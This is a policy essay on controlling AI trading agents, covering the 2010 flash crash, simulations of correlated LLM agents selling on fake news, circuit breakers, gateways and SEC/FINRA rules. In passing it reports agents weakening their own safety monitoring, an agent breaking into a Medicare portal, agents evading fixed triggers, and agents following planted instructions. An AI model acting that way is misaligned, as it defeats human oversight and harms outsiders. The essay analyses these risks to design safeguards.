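Limits on each agent can't reliably prevent a cascade, because a cascade can happen without any agent exceeding its limit. If hundreds of agents react to the same news by selling the same share, the price may collapse even if every order is small and affordable. Some limits make such falls milder, but others make them worse by forcing agents to sell or by removing buyers just when sellers need them.

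### 100,000 agents within their limits

Most of the failures described so far involved one actor doing far too much, and a cap on that actor's total exposure would have limited the damage. In a cascade, many actors each do a permitted amount, and each one's actions give the others a reason to do the same.

Suppose 100,000 people each have an agent that may place at most $1,000 of orders, and all the agents use their full allowance in the same minute:

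100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

No gateway rejects any order. The number of agents is realistic, since about 200,000 Robinhood customers had agent accounts by November 2026. The $100 million would hardly matter if it were spread across the whole US stock market, but it could matter a great deal in one rarely traded share. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulates a market in which selling about $12 million of a share over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6 percent.

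The danger depends on how far the agents act in the same direction. If each agent either buys or sells $1,000 at random, the purchases and sales almost cancel out. If the choices of any two agents have an average correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the typical gap between purchases and sales is

*v* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of agents and *v* is the size of each order.

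| Correlation between agents | Typical imbalance |
|---|---|
| 0 | $316,000 |
| 0.01 | $10 million |
| 0.5 | $71 million |
| 1 | $100 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two agents, but it makes the imbalance about 30 times as large. Neither testing a single agent nor seeing a clean record at its gateway provides any information about ρ.

### Copies and accounts at several gateways

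An owner can also get around a per-agent limit by running several agents. If the limit is $1,000 per agent, an owner with 50 agents can spend $50,000, or $250,000 with 50 agents at each of five brokers. This can happen unintentionally, because an agent may start helper agents to divide up its work, and each helper may receive its own limit.

A gateway that keeps a running total can catch one account splitting its orders, and a broker can divide one limit among five exchanges because it controls access to all of them. But a broker can't see what its customer's agents are doing at another broker.

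The natural remedy is to apply the limit to each owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that every agent in a market, including those created by other agents, have a permanent, unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. A gateway could then add up everything an owner's agents do. Separate gateways would still have to share their totals, and competing companies may not want to reveal their customers' activity to each other.

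A limit on each owner deals with copies of an agent, but it doesn't prevent the $100 million in the example, because 100,000 different owners each stay within their own limits.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is the best-documented cascade among automated traders. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint staff report on it that autumn. In a speech titled *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC adviser Berman (2010) explained how the staff reached their conclusions.

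The fall began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., an asset manager began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against falling share prices. According to the joint report, the firm had set its algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

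Buyers had been withdrawing all day, and now they almost disappeared.

| Time | Contracts that buyers were offering to buy |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 15,000 |
| About four minutes later | About 1,000 |

The price dropped 5 percent in five minutes. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's systems automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The joint report found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers began to return, and the price started to recover soon after trading resumed. The asset manager kept selling throughout. It sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising, so its orders alone can't explain the fall, and the response of other traders also mattered.

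The fall then spread to individual shares, where buyers also withdrew. Market makers and high-speed traders told SEC staff they had cut back or stopped trading because prices were moving too fast and they were hitting limits on their positions, risk, losses and systems. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real.

Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, was down 23 percent at one point and 36 percent a minute later. Within five minutes of its low, the price had risen by more than a quarter. Berman was struck that buyers across the entire market had not put up about $25 million for its shares at the 23 percent discount. Hundreds of other shares and funds fell to absurd prices, some to a penny or less.

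Trading speed alone is a poor explanation for the wave of selling. Seventeen high-frequency firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of trading by value, about the same share as on surrounding days. They became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in line with everyone else, and traded much less afterward. Berman concluded that they had neither directly caused the selling nor steadied the market.

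### Would checks on each order have caught it?

Checks on individual orders almost certainly would not have stopped the initial fall. The seller was hedging a $75 billion portfolio, could afford the trades, and intended to sell that many contracts. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, reported that its credit controls, order size limits and price checks all worked as designed that day. It also reported that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the firm was selling. CME had an interest in defending its market, but its figures are consistent with the regulators' account. The SEC had not yet adopted the market access rule, which in any case does not cover futures.

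A limit on the seller's pace might have helped. Suppose 50,000 contracts traded in the last minute, so the algorithm sells 9 percent of that, or 4,500. Fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth among themselves, and volume doubles. The algorithm now sells 9,000 a minute, although no new buyers have appeared. Berman noted that the algorithm had no throttle based on price or time. An instruction to stop after a fall of, say, 2 percent would have broken this loop.

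An agent's gateway could contain a similar rule, but someone would have to think of it in advance, and it would need data on the market as well as the order. The size, price and duplicate checks in the market access rule all flag orders that look like mistakes, and these orders were not mistakes.

Price checks would have been more useful a few minutes later, when shares were trading for pennies. Some market makers had posted "stub quotes", placeholder prices so far from the market that they expected nobody to accept them. Once the real buyers had gone, orders to sell at any available price reached these placeholders. A broker that compared each sale with the price five minutes earlier could have blocked many of those trades.

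### Testing individual limits on a crowd of agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests how well limits on individual agents prevent a cascade. The researchers first recorded how three language models traded in different situations, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100.

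In one scenario, a fake headline reported that the company was under investigation. The price fell by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents based on a DeepSeek model, in 92 percent of runs with 200 agents, and in every run with 300. The agents and their limits were the same each time, so testing a single agent could not have revealed the difference in risk.

The price fell much further because the agents sold quickly. Together, 400 agents held 120,000 shares, which the market could have absorbed over ten minutes with a price fall of 2.6 percent. The agents sold within about four minutes, and the price fell by 9.6 percent.

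The researchers then added controls. The table shows the average fall for 400 DeepSeek agents after the fake headline and in a separate crash that other traders started.

| Control | After the fake headline | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Limits on each agent's position and loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Ten-minute freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

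The individual limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 percent of the value of a full position. These limits kept the agents from deepening the crash that began elsewhere. They were less effective after the headline, because agents could sell everything before they had lost anything, and 6 percent of runs still crashed.

The outcome depends heavily on what the limit does when an agent reaches it. Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically when the price falls to a certain level. When the researchers replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3 percent, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. A stop-loss protects its owner if nobody else has one, but in these simulations the first agents to reach the threshold sold, which pushed the price down to other agents' thresholds, and they sold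 too.

### When identical limits remove the buyers

The simulation's results are encouraging for limits that simply stop an agent from trading, but its design favors such limits. The agents do most of the damage by selling, so halting them removes sellers. The traders who buy below $100 follow a fixed formula and never reach a limit. On May 6, by contrast, many of the firms that stopped trading would normally have been buying.

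For example, ten market makers might share all incoming sales equally while sellers offer 100 contracts a minute. If each market maker may hold at most 100 contracts, they all reach their limits after ten minutes, leaving no buyers in the eleventh.

If the agents instead have different limits, from 55 contracts to 145 in steps of ten, they can still hold 1,000 contracts in total, but the first one drops out after five and a half minutes and the others follow gradually. The price can start falling earlier and more slowly, which gives bargain hunters time to arrive. Varying the limits doesn't add buying power, so enough selling would still fill every limit.

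In a simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), AI trading agents that started with identical portfolios ran out of cash or shares at similar moments. Ross and colleagues expect this to happen whichever company's model the agents use. Real customers of a popular gateway could also reach their limits at similar moments if most of them kept the defaults.

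Berman seems to have drawn the opposite lesson. He complained that firms' automatic pauses on May 6 did not all happen at the same time or in the same way. He compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, so nobody can see properly.

The worst case is when many buyers stop together while the market stays open to sellers. A market-wide pause avoids this because it stops the sellers too. A firm cannot arrange such a pause alone, however carefully it sets its own limits.

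### Do agents built on the same models act alike?

The evidence suggests that agents often make similar choices and that using models from different companies is a weak safeguard. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. What remained was still correlated across models, so averaging it over more models could not reduce the variability below roughly half that of a single model.

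More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Competition among AI companies may therefore not keep agents' behavior varied. But seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the finding is probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

Correlation among agents can also be useful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, when the agents had accurate information about a share's value, replacing more of the random traders with agents kept the price closer to that value. The agents all bought when the share was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive.

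The effect reversed when every agent also received commentary saying that the valuation was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI agents trading, average pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders. Only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the commentary was generic. The misleading commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value, so part of the result may come from agents following instructions. An attacker could plant such instructions, but ordinary bad news would not contain them.

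*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives evidence on both sides. It tested three small, fast models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on the fake investigation and on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model chose to sell.

| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company under investigation (invented for the test) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
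| Fake press release from the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from a news agency's hacked account, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

All three models fell for the press release, but Luna usually replied that the tweet and the Pentagon report needed confirmation. In the simulation, the tweet therefore had no effect on a market of Luna agents, whereas the market crashed every time with 300 agents based on either of the other models. When prices fell without any news, Luna did nothing, DeepSeek sold shares that were already losing money, and Gemini often bought.

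Direct tests of copying have also had mixed results. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding experiment using AI agents. Agents told to maximize profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, though they passed up most of those opportunities. They were also more likely than agents without that instruction to follow the crowd when doing so was not profitable.

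*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that herding increases the risk of extreme losses for the system, whether or not copying others is rational for the individual. An agent that sells early in a panic may be serving its owner well while adding to that risk.

### Pausing the whole market

No individual limit can take activity across the whole market into account, so exchanges have controls that do. A trading halt temporarily stops all trading in a security. A price band lets trading continue but prevents trades at prices too far from the recent average.

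Such controls need to cover every place where people can trade. On May 6, the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges did not. CME Group noted in its account that Procter & Gamble and Accenture kept falling as orders went to other venues, and that Accenture traded at one cent. The traders SEC staff interviewed said the slowdowns worried them but did not stop them from trading. The mismatch was probably not a main cause of the crash, but the slowdowns clearly failed to protect those shares.

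The SEC soon approved a coordinated trading pause for any large company's shares that moved 10 percent in five minutes. About a dozen stocks triggered it within a few months. Exchanges later replaced it with Limit Up-Limit Down, which combines price bands with pauses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* models this system with a band 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

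In 300 simulated runs of the fake headline with 200 or 400 agents, this system never paused trading. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose a $100 share falls by $2 a minute for four minutes:

- The price after four minutes is $92.
- The average over the last five minutes, including one minute at $100, is $96.80.
- The lower edge of the band is 95 percent of $96.80, or $91.96.

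The share has lost 8 percent but is still 4 cents inside a 5 percent band. The band's designers must choose how quickly the reference price adjusts. If it adjusts quickly, a steady slide can continue without breaching the band, but if it adjusts slowly, the band may block trading after genuine news.

The freeze in the earlier table worked better because it reacted to sharp falls within one minute. But it also interrupted ordinary trading, stopping 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average in an hour without any shock.

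### Circuit breakers for networks of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want similar controls for agents that trade services with each other. They imagine an agent economy, kept separate from real financial systems, whose operators control who enters and what can affect the outside world. If activity became abnormal, circuit breakers would respond in stages. Mild measures would raise the cost of transactions or limit the request rate of very fast agents. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out what was wrong.

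The emergency measures include slowing down dealings between agents. The trading simulation offers some evidence that this would help. When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the crash that began elsewhere deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest very small taxes on transactions to discourage agents from flooding a system with nearly free requests. In one of their examples, agents fill a shared database with repetitive text, which makes it slower and less accurate for everyone. This can happen even when each agent is well within its own limit. A fee that rises with the amount of repetition would make each agent's owner pay for some of that harm.

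A full pause is riskier for agents than for share trading. A halted share trade usually waits, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than before. Operators would need to decide in advance which work is essential and how each task can stop safely. They would also need to track work that an agent has passed to other agents, which might otherwise continue after the first one had stopped.

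### Who could take the measurements?

An exchange can run a price band because it already has every price it needs, but networks of agents often have no comparable measure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for sudden increases in transactions between agents and unusual concentrations of computing power in one group, and tracking how quickly agents create new tools. These measurements must be compared with a record of normal activity, since a surge in purchases could come from a malfunction or a holiday sale.

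The flash crash shows the risk of relying on convenient indicators. Berman noted that the gap between buying and selling prices in the E-Mini stayed narrow as the price fell, and the number of orders close to the current price had looked stable for most of the day. A monitor that tracked these usual signs would have reported a healthy market until very late, because only the complete list of orders showed that buyers were disappearing.

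Agents could also learn to avoid a fixed trigger. If a network pauses when an agent makes 1,000 requests a minute, an agent might make only 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as auditors do. But honest owners then could not predict when their agents would stop or test how they would cope.

Who can collect the data depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organization controls, shared systems with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority, such as the public internet. The table applies that distinction to the controls discussed here.

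| Control | What it must measure | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one owner's agents | The owner's activity at every gateway | Each gateway for its own customers; nobody across gateways without shared identities |
| Price band or trading halt | Recent prices | The exchange, or several exchanges together |
| Slowing unusually fast agents | Requests per agent | Each gateway or online service |
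| Pause across an agent network | Transactions among all the agents | The operator of a closed or shared network; nobody on the open internet |
| Warning of correlated behavior | How different models respond to the same events | Researchers in tests; in live use, only someone who knows which model is behind each action |

The investigation of May 6 suggests that even willing companies would find it hard to combine their records. The CFTC assembled the E-Mini data in a few weeks because those contracts traded on one exchange. For shares, a dedicated SEC team needed three months to merge data that the exchanges kept in different formats, and most of its analysis was accurate only to the minute. Shortly after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of every order, but brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020.

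Those exchanges were regulated, used similar kinds of orders and had to answer the SEC's questions. Agent gateways record refunds, emails, file changes and purchases, and the companies that run them have no common format or shared regulator. A gateway could report a few simple totals, such as requests per minute and the models in use, without revealing what each customer was doing. These totals might show that agents were acting together, though not why.

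## Who would run the gateways, and what would stop agents going around them?

No single company can run a gateway for every agent. Brokers can do the equivalent job in share trading because orders reach an exchange only through them and regulators can punish a broker that skips the checks. Agents can reach most of the services they use without going through a similar intermediary. The best candidates to run gateways are firms that control access to something valuable and already answer to a regulator, such as banks, brokers and card issuers.

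### What makes the market access rule enforceable

Exchanges accept orders only from their members, and only registered brokers can be members. A trading firm that dislikes its broker's limits can switch to another broker, but the new one has to run checks too. An algorithm can't trade on an exchange without a broker, so the SEC needs to supervise roughly 1,375 brokers rather than find every trading algorithm in the country.

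Each order also carries the broker's identifier, so after an accident investigators know from the start which broker let the orders through and has to answer for them, even though finding the faulty code may take months. The broker has reason to check orders carefully because it owes the money if a customer can't pay, and regulators can fine it for poor checks even if nobody has lost anything.

Naked access spread even though membership, identifiers and legal responsibility existed before the rule. The rule added a duty that applied to every broker at once. The SEC also wanted a single standard across all exchanges, so that firms could not move their trading to the exchange with the weakest requirements.

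Some firms that aren't brokers send orders to alternative trading systems. One commenter suggested that the broker clearing those trades should run the checks, since it stands to lose money if the customer can't pay. The SEC chose the system's operator instead because it was better placed to check orders before they traded. Anyone deciding who should check AI agents' actions may face a similar choice, because the party with the most money at stake can't always stop the action.

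### Comparing the candidates

The table compares five parties that could run the checks on an agent. The "service acted upon" is whatever the agent is trying to use or change, such as a bank account, an online shop or a hospital's records system.

| Candidate | Does it see every action? | Can it block the action? | Does it bear the loss? | Can a regulator reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Only requests that its own servers generate; nothing if the owner runs a downloaded model | Partly: it can refuse or close the account, but other software carries out the action | Rarely; liability is unsettled | Large developers, yes; small or foreign ones, with difficulty |
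| Cloud host | It sees traffic, but often not what the traffic means | It can shut the agent down, but needs a gateway to block one action | Very little | Large hosts, yes, but the agent can run elsewhere |
| Deploying firm | Yes, if every request goes through its gateway | Yes | Its own losses, but not all the harm to others | In principle, but there are too many to inspect |
| Payment issuer | Only payments | Yes, before the money moves | Some, such as fraud and unpaid credit | Yes, usually through existing financial regulation |
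| Service acted upon | Only the requests that reach it | Yes | Often, if the damage is to its own systems | Banks and brokers, yes; most websites, hardly |

One argument for having model developers run the gateways is that a few companies supply most of the leading models. A drawback is that the developer often doesn't run the part of the agent that acts. Reid and colleagues distinguish the model, which does the planning, from the harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results. If the harness runs on the owner's computer, the developer may see the model write a program to delete temporary files without learning how many files the program deleted. An owner can also switch between models from several developers, and then none of them has a running total of the agent's actions.

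A cloud host has a similar problem. It can see that a customer's program is sending thousands of messages, but encryption usually hides their contents. Shutting the program down is useful as a last resort, but it is much too drastic for a refund that is $100 over the limit. Hosts such as Amazon and Google can do better when a customer uses their gateways, but the customer still writes the rules.

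The deploying firm can best see what an agent is doing, because it knows what it asked the agent to do and can require every request to pass through one place. But deploying firms are much harder to supervise because there are so many of them. Robinhood's customers with agent accounts alone outnumber the brokers the SEC expected its rule to cover by around 145 to one. A regulator could review Robinhood's settings but not those of each customer.

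A payment issuer can enforce a spending limit wherever the agent shops, but it learns nothing about deleted files or leaked passwords.

An agent can't bypass a gateway run by the service it is acting on. It might avoid its owner's gateway by connecting directly to the owner's bank, but it would still have to pass through the bank's own gateway. The drawback is that each service can monitor only its own part of the agent's work. A hospital's records system could limit an agent to 50 patient files a day, but it would not detect the agent emailing those files to the wrong person.

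A broker that lets customers' agents trade does well on all four counts, at least for trading at that broker. It sees every order, can reject any of them, may lose money if the customer cannot pay, and needs a registration to stay in business. This is largely why finance is the easiest place to copy the market access rule. Elsewhere, the firm deploying the agent would have to run a gateway that covers the agent's work as a whole, and the most sensitive services would need their own limits for requests the gateway misses.

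### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

The market access rule bars customers from controlling the checks on their own orders. By the same principle, neither an AI agent nor anyone who gains from looser limits should be able to change the agent's limits. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is a reason to keep limits where agents can't alter them.

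The gateway should hold the passwords and keys that services require, so that an agent that tries to go around it can't log in. Raising a limit should require a login that the agent can't use. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the gateway's code, delete its records or start a copy of itself under a different account.

A company can easily break these conditions by accident. Many companies use agents to maintain their software, and an agent with administrator rights over a company's servers can probably change a gateway that runs on them. The company could prevent this by running the gateway under a separate account that no agent administers, and by having a person approve every change to the gateway's code.

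Under the SEC's version of the principle, a broker also may not rely on checks built by the customer or the customer's affiliates. Applied strictly, this would stop a company from relying solely on the agent's developer for its gateway. The developer wants its product to finish tasks and may prefer looser limits. If the developer uses the same model to judge the agent's actions, the judge may make the same mistakes as the agent. A fixed spending limit is less of a concern because the company can choose the amount and test whether the limit works.

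The owner is harder to deal with. A company has good reason to set a sensible limit on how much of its own money its agent can waste. But if the agent sends a million unwanted emails, most of the nuisance falls on other people, and the company may even profit. The market access rule lets brokers set the limits on their own trading, but their capital is at risk and regulators inspect them. Even so, Knight set up its own controls badly and nearly went bankrupt. When an agent mainly endangers outsiders, someone other than its owner should set at least one of the limits. For unwanted emails, this could be the email provider.

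### Agents on private computers

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and combine it with a free harness such as OpenClaw, one of the open-source options Reid and colleagues mention. When the model runs on a private computer, no developer or cloud host sees what the agent is doing. A law requiring the computer's owner to install a gateway would be almost impossible to enforce, and an owner who wanted to cause harm would remove the gateway.

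This objection is decisive against any scheme that depends on controlling the computer the agent runs on, but it matters less when the agent needs something from a regulated firm. An agent on a laptop still has to go through a broker to buy shares on an exchange, and through a card issuer to pay by card. Limits at those firms apply no matter where the model runs or who wrote the harness.

Self-hosted agents are therefore most worrying when they can do damage without going through a regulated firm. They can post messages, send files or probe public websites for weaknesses without spending any money. The Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into was a public website, so the agent didn't need permission from a broker-like firm. A gateway at OpenAI might have stopped that agent, but a self-hosted agent could have tried the same thing without going through a gateway.

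### Services that accept ungated traffic

An agent that uses its owner's password in an ordinary web browser can look exactly like its owner, so a rule requiring services to reject agents without a gateway would often be unworkable.

One remedy is to give agents their own credentials. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees" with their own logins, each with a human manager responsible for its training and quality control. A separate login partly serves the purpose of a broker's identifier, because the bank can trace an action to one agent and could cancel that agent's login without locking out anybody else. A public-facing service could similarly give each customer's agent a limited key and ask for the customer's fingerprint before allowing anything beyond the limit.

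But customers can still give an agent their main password, and some will because it is more convenient. The service could instead apply the same limits to everyone. A bank that caps online transfers at $5,000 a day doesn't have to work out whether a person or a program is asking. This is closer to the SEC's approach, which covers orders typed by hand as well as those from algorithms. People will sometimes reach the limits too, so the service needs a secure way for them to request higher ones that an agent can't complete.

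Neither remedy works if nobody operates the service in the usual sense. SEC chairman Paul Atkins pointed out in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that a single piece of crypto software can carry out a trade, manage the collateral and settle the transaction within seconds. This software doesn't fit neatly into legal categories such as broker, exchange and clearing agency. An agent with its own crypto wallet could trade through it without borrowing anyone's access, and a duty on brokers would apply to no one. Atkins wants the SEC to consider how its definitions of brokers and exchanges should apply to these systems.

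### What a mandate would cost

The main argument for making limits compulsory is that the people who choose an agent's limits don't bear all the harm when the limits fail. Competition makes this worse if customers prefer the product that interrupts them least. A legal minimum would stop companies from gaining business by dropping their checks, as some brokers did before 2010.

One commenter told the SEC that applying the rule to all market access, not just naked access, would produce duplicative, unnecessary and costly regulation. The SEC replied that careful brokers already had most of the necessary controls, especially for their own trading and traditional customers, so the rule would add little to their costs.

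That reply applies to large companies that already use gateways, but not to a florist with one agent and no technical staff. Writing and testing rules for every tool could cost the florist more than the agent saves. A mandate could avoid much of this expense by placing the duty on the card issuer, the bank and the email provider, which would build each control once and offer it to all their customers. The florist would then only have to choose a monthly limit. These firms would pass some of the cost on in their fees, but would spread it over many more people.

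Delay is a weaker objection than it was for high-frequency traders, because automatic checks take a tiny fraction of the time an agent needs to choose an action. A mandate for automatic limits would therefore slow agents very little. But the approval software that Waghmare and Sufi tested would have asked a person about 1.6 questions per run, so if each answer took ten minutes, the average run would spend 16 minutes waiting. Requiring a person to approve every action could remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

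Privacy is a more serious problem, because a gateway that checks everything an agent does can also record it. Saurack notes that US financial regulators haven't decided whether a prompt to an AI system counts as a business record, but lawyers are advising firms to treat it as one, and brokers generally have to keep such records for at least three years. A gateway's log could therefore become a detailed account of customers' finances and employees' work, which would be valuable to a thief.

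Simple limits need much less information. To enforce a monthly spending cap, the gateway needs only the amount of each purchase and a running total, and it could delete the rest. A company can also run the gateway on its own computers, so no outsider sees the data. But some of the most useful checks, such as comparing an email with the task the agent received, require the gateway to read the contents. A law that required those checks would reduce privacy more than one that required only counts and totals.

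When a broker uses an outside supplier's gateway, existing privacy law may help, because under the SEC's amended Regulation S-P a broker's duty to protect customer data extends to suppliers that can access it. The broker must also tell customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorized access to their personal data, even if it happened at a supplier. Small companies in other industries may not have an equivalent duty.

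A mandate could also lead companies to set limits too high to be useful. If the rule required only that a spending limit exist, a company could comply by setting it at $1 billion, and Merrill Lynch's order limits were not much more useful than that. A regulator could publish standard spending limits for different kinds of customer and require a written reason for exceeding them. It could also ask companies to show that their limits would have stopped a set of known accidents.

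This would be much harder for actions without a price, because any standard figure would be a guess, and companies might treat it as proof of safety. Starting with money would make sense because those limits are easy to define and test. Other actions could be added once there is evidence about what normal use looks like.

### Could companies do this voluntarily?

Some companies already restrict AI agents without a rule requiring it. Robinhood, for example, keeps agents' money in a separate account and offers a card with a spending limit. Companies are also buying gateways to protect themselves, and they may know better than a regulator which actions are dangerous in their business.

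Early rules can also lock in the wrong technology. Atkins praised the SEC's handling of electronic trading systems in the late 1990s, when the agency gave firms informal guidance for several years before adopting tailored rules. Those rules let the systems register as brokers and avoid the heavier requirements for exchanges. But the precedent is less reassuring than Atkins suggests. These alternative trading systems could take unchecked orders from firms that weren't brokers, and the SEC didn't close that gap until it adopted the market access rule in 2010.

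Nauman Anees, who runs the broker ThinkMarkets, says in Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* that any rules on AI would be difficult to implement and enforce. His firm sells a plug-in that lets AI models operate a customer's brokerage account, so it has an interest in how AI is regulated. He is probably right about rules for the models themselves, but a limit at the broker doesn't require anyone to understand or inspect the model.

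The growth of naked access is the best evidence against relying on voluntary limits. Brokers were already liable for their customers' orders, which gave them a strong reason to check those orders, yet Aite estimated that naked access grew from 9 to 38 percent of US stock trading in four years. Most buyers of AI agents don't care about a delay of microseconds, so the pressure to drop automatic checks should be weaker than it was in trading. But the pressure to drop approvals may be just as strong, since people notice each interruption and rarely see the accident it prevented.

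Reid and colleagues expect some coordination gaps to remain that neither individual organizations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Adding up one owner's activity across competing gateways is a likely example. Voluntary limits should work reasonably well when a company would bear most of the harm its agent could cause. They are much less likely to protect outsiders, who have no say in how the limits are set.

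Waiting is also risky. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (the blog elmerdata.ai, 2026) argues that regulators lose their power to set terms once systems are in wide use, because product teams and lawyers have settled the defaults by then. Agent trading has spread quickly. *Is agentic trading safe?* (Finder, 2026) lists products from Public, Robinhood, Coinbase and SoFi that all appeared between the end of March and late June.

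### How existing law treats customers' trading agents

The market access rule already covers a retail customer's agent when its orders go to an exchange, although the limits may be far larger than the customer's account.

Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the third-party agents that customers connect, according to Finder. This is compatible with the rule, which requires the broker with market access to control the orders but not to understand what produced them. The rule also bans brokers from relying on customers' technology, so a limit built into a customer's agent presumably cannot replace the broker's own checks.

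LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), written by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, reports that Robinhood's terms make the customer bear all the risk of an agent's trades. Those terms can settle who pays for a bad trade as between Robinhood and its customer, but they cannot cancel a broker's duties to the SEC. The lawyers expect the agent's developer, the platform and the customer to dispute who is responsible when an agent causes harm. They compare this with the dispute over whether developers of crypto software are liable for how people use it, which years of litigation have not clearly resolved.

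It is also unsettled whether a company that supplies a trading agent must register as a broker or an investment adviser. Fraud and manipulation cases often depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades. If an agent does this without instructions, it is unclear whose intent a court should examine. Pre-trade limits avoid this problem because a broker can reject an oversized order without knowing why the agent placed it.

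The market access rule does not cover futures. For those markets, LexBlog cites a December 2024 letter in which CFTC staff reminded regulated firms that existing requirements apply when they use AI, but did not explain how to apply the rules that depend on intent.

### The questions to the SEC

On June 23, 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened its platform to agents, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about agent trading. They asked whether the agency had required or recommended safeguards such as limits on funding, positions and order sizes. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses a third party's agent, what liability the agent's developer has, and when the developer must register. Their last question was whether the SEC has enough power to deal with the risks or needs a new law.

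The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. The SEC had published none by August 13, according to elmerdata.ai, and no public reply seems to have appeared since. That isn't very surprising, because the letter came from members of the minority party and had no legal force. The SEC may also have replied privately.

Atkins had given a partial answer in May, when he said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. (He was giving his own views, not the Commission's.) Responsibility is clear enough when a broker builds its own agent. As elmerdata.ai points out, it is much less clear when the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent, and the customer connects the two. Any of the three could be said to have deployed the agent.

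Brokers face a practical version of the same question. In a co-written article, Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, asks how far a trading firm should test the agents that its customers connect, and whether supporting an agent implies that the firm approves of it. Testing a few agents may make the firm appear to vouch for them, but it may admit dangerous ones if it tests none. Limits on orders are useful whether or not the firm tests agents.

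The SEC does not seem to be preparing a rule on the subject. Atkins set out the agency's plans in July in *Statement by Chair Atkins on the 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. According to elmerdata.ai, the statement contains no proposal on agent trading.

### FINRA's position

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, applies its existing rules, such as those on supervision and record-keeping, to AI as it would to any other technology. *GenAI*, a section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms developing agents consider how to restrict what the agents can do, where to involve a person, and how to track the agents' actions. These suggestions concern agents that a brokerage firm uses in its own business, not agents that its customers connect.

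*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, lists agents that carry out trades among the types that firms have begun to explore. It asks firms for feedback to inform future guidance but creates no new requirements. By July, FINRA had not started formal rulemaking on AI, according to Saurack, who expects further guidance and eventually rules on customer communications and supervisory systems. Rules on those subjects would not necessarily limit an agent's actions.

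### Outside finance

No prominent proposal outside finance appears to require limits on the number, size or total value of an agent's actions, although a narrower or local bill may exist. The nearest equivalent in Saurack's survey is guidance on consumer-facing agents that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published in March 2026. It emphasizes transparency, human oversight and designing agents to comply with the law from the start. A company could follow all of that advice without limiting how much its agent can spend or delete.
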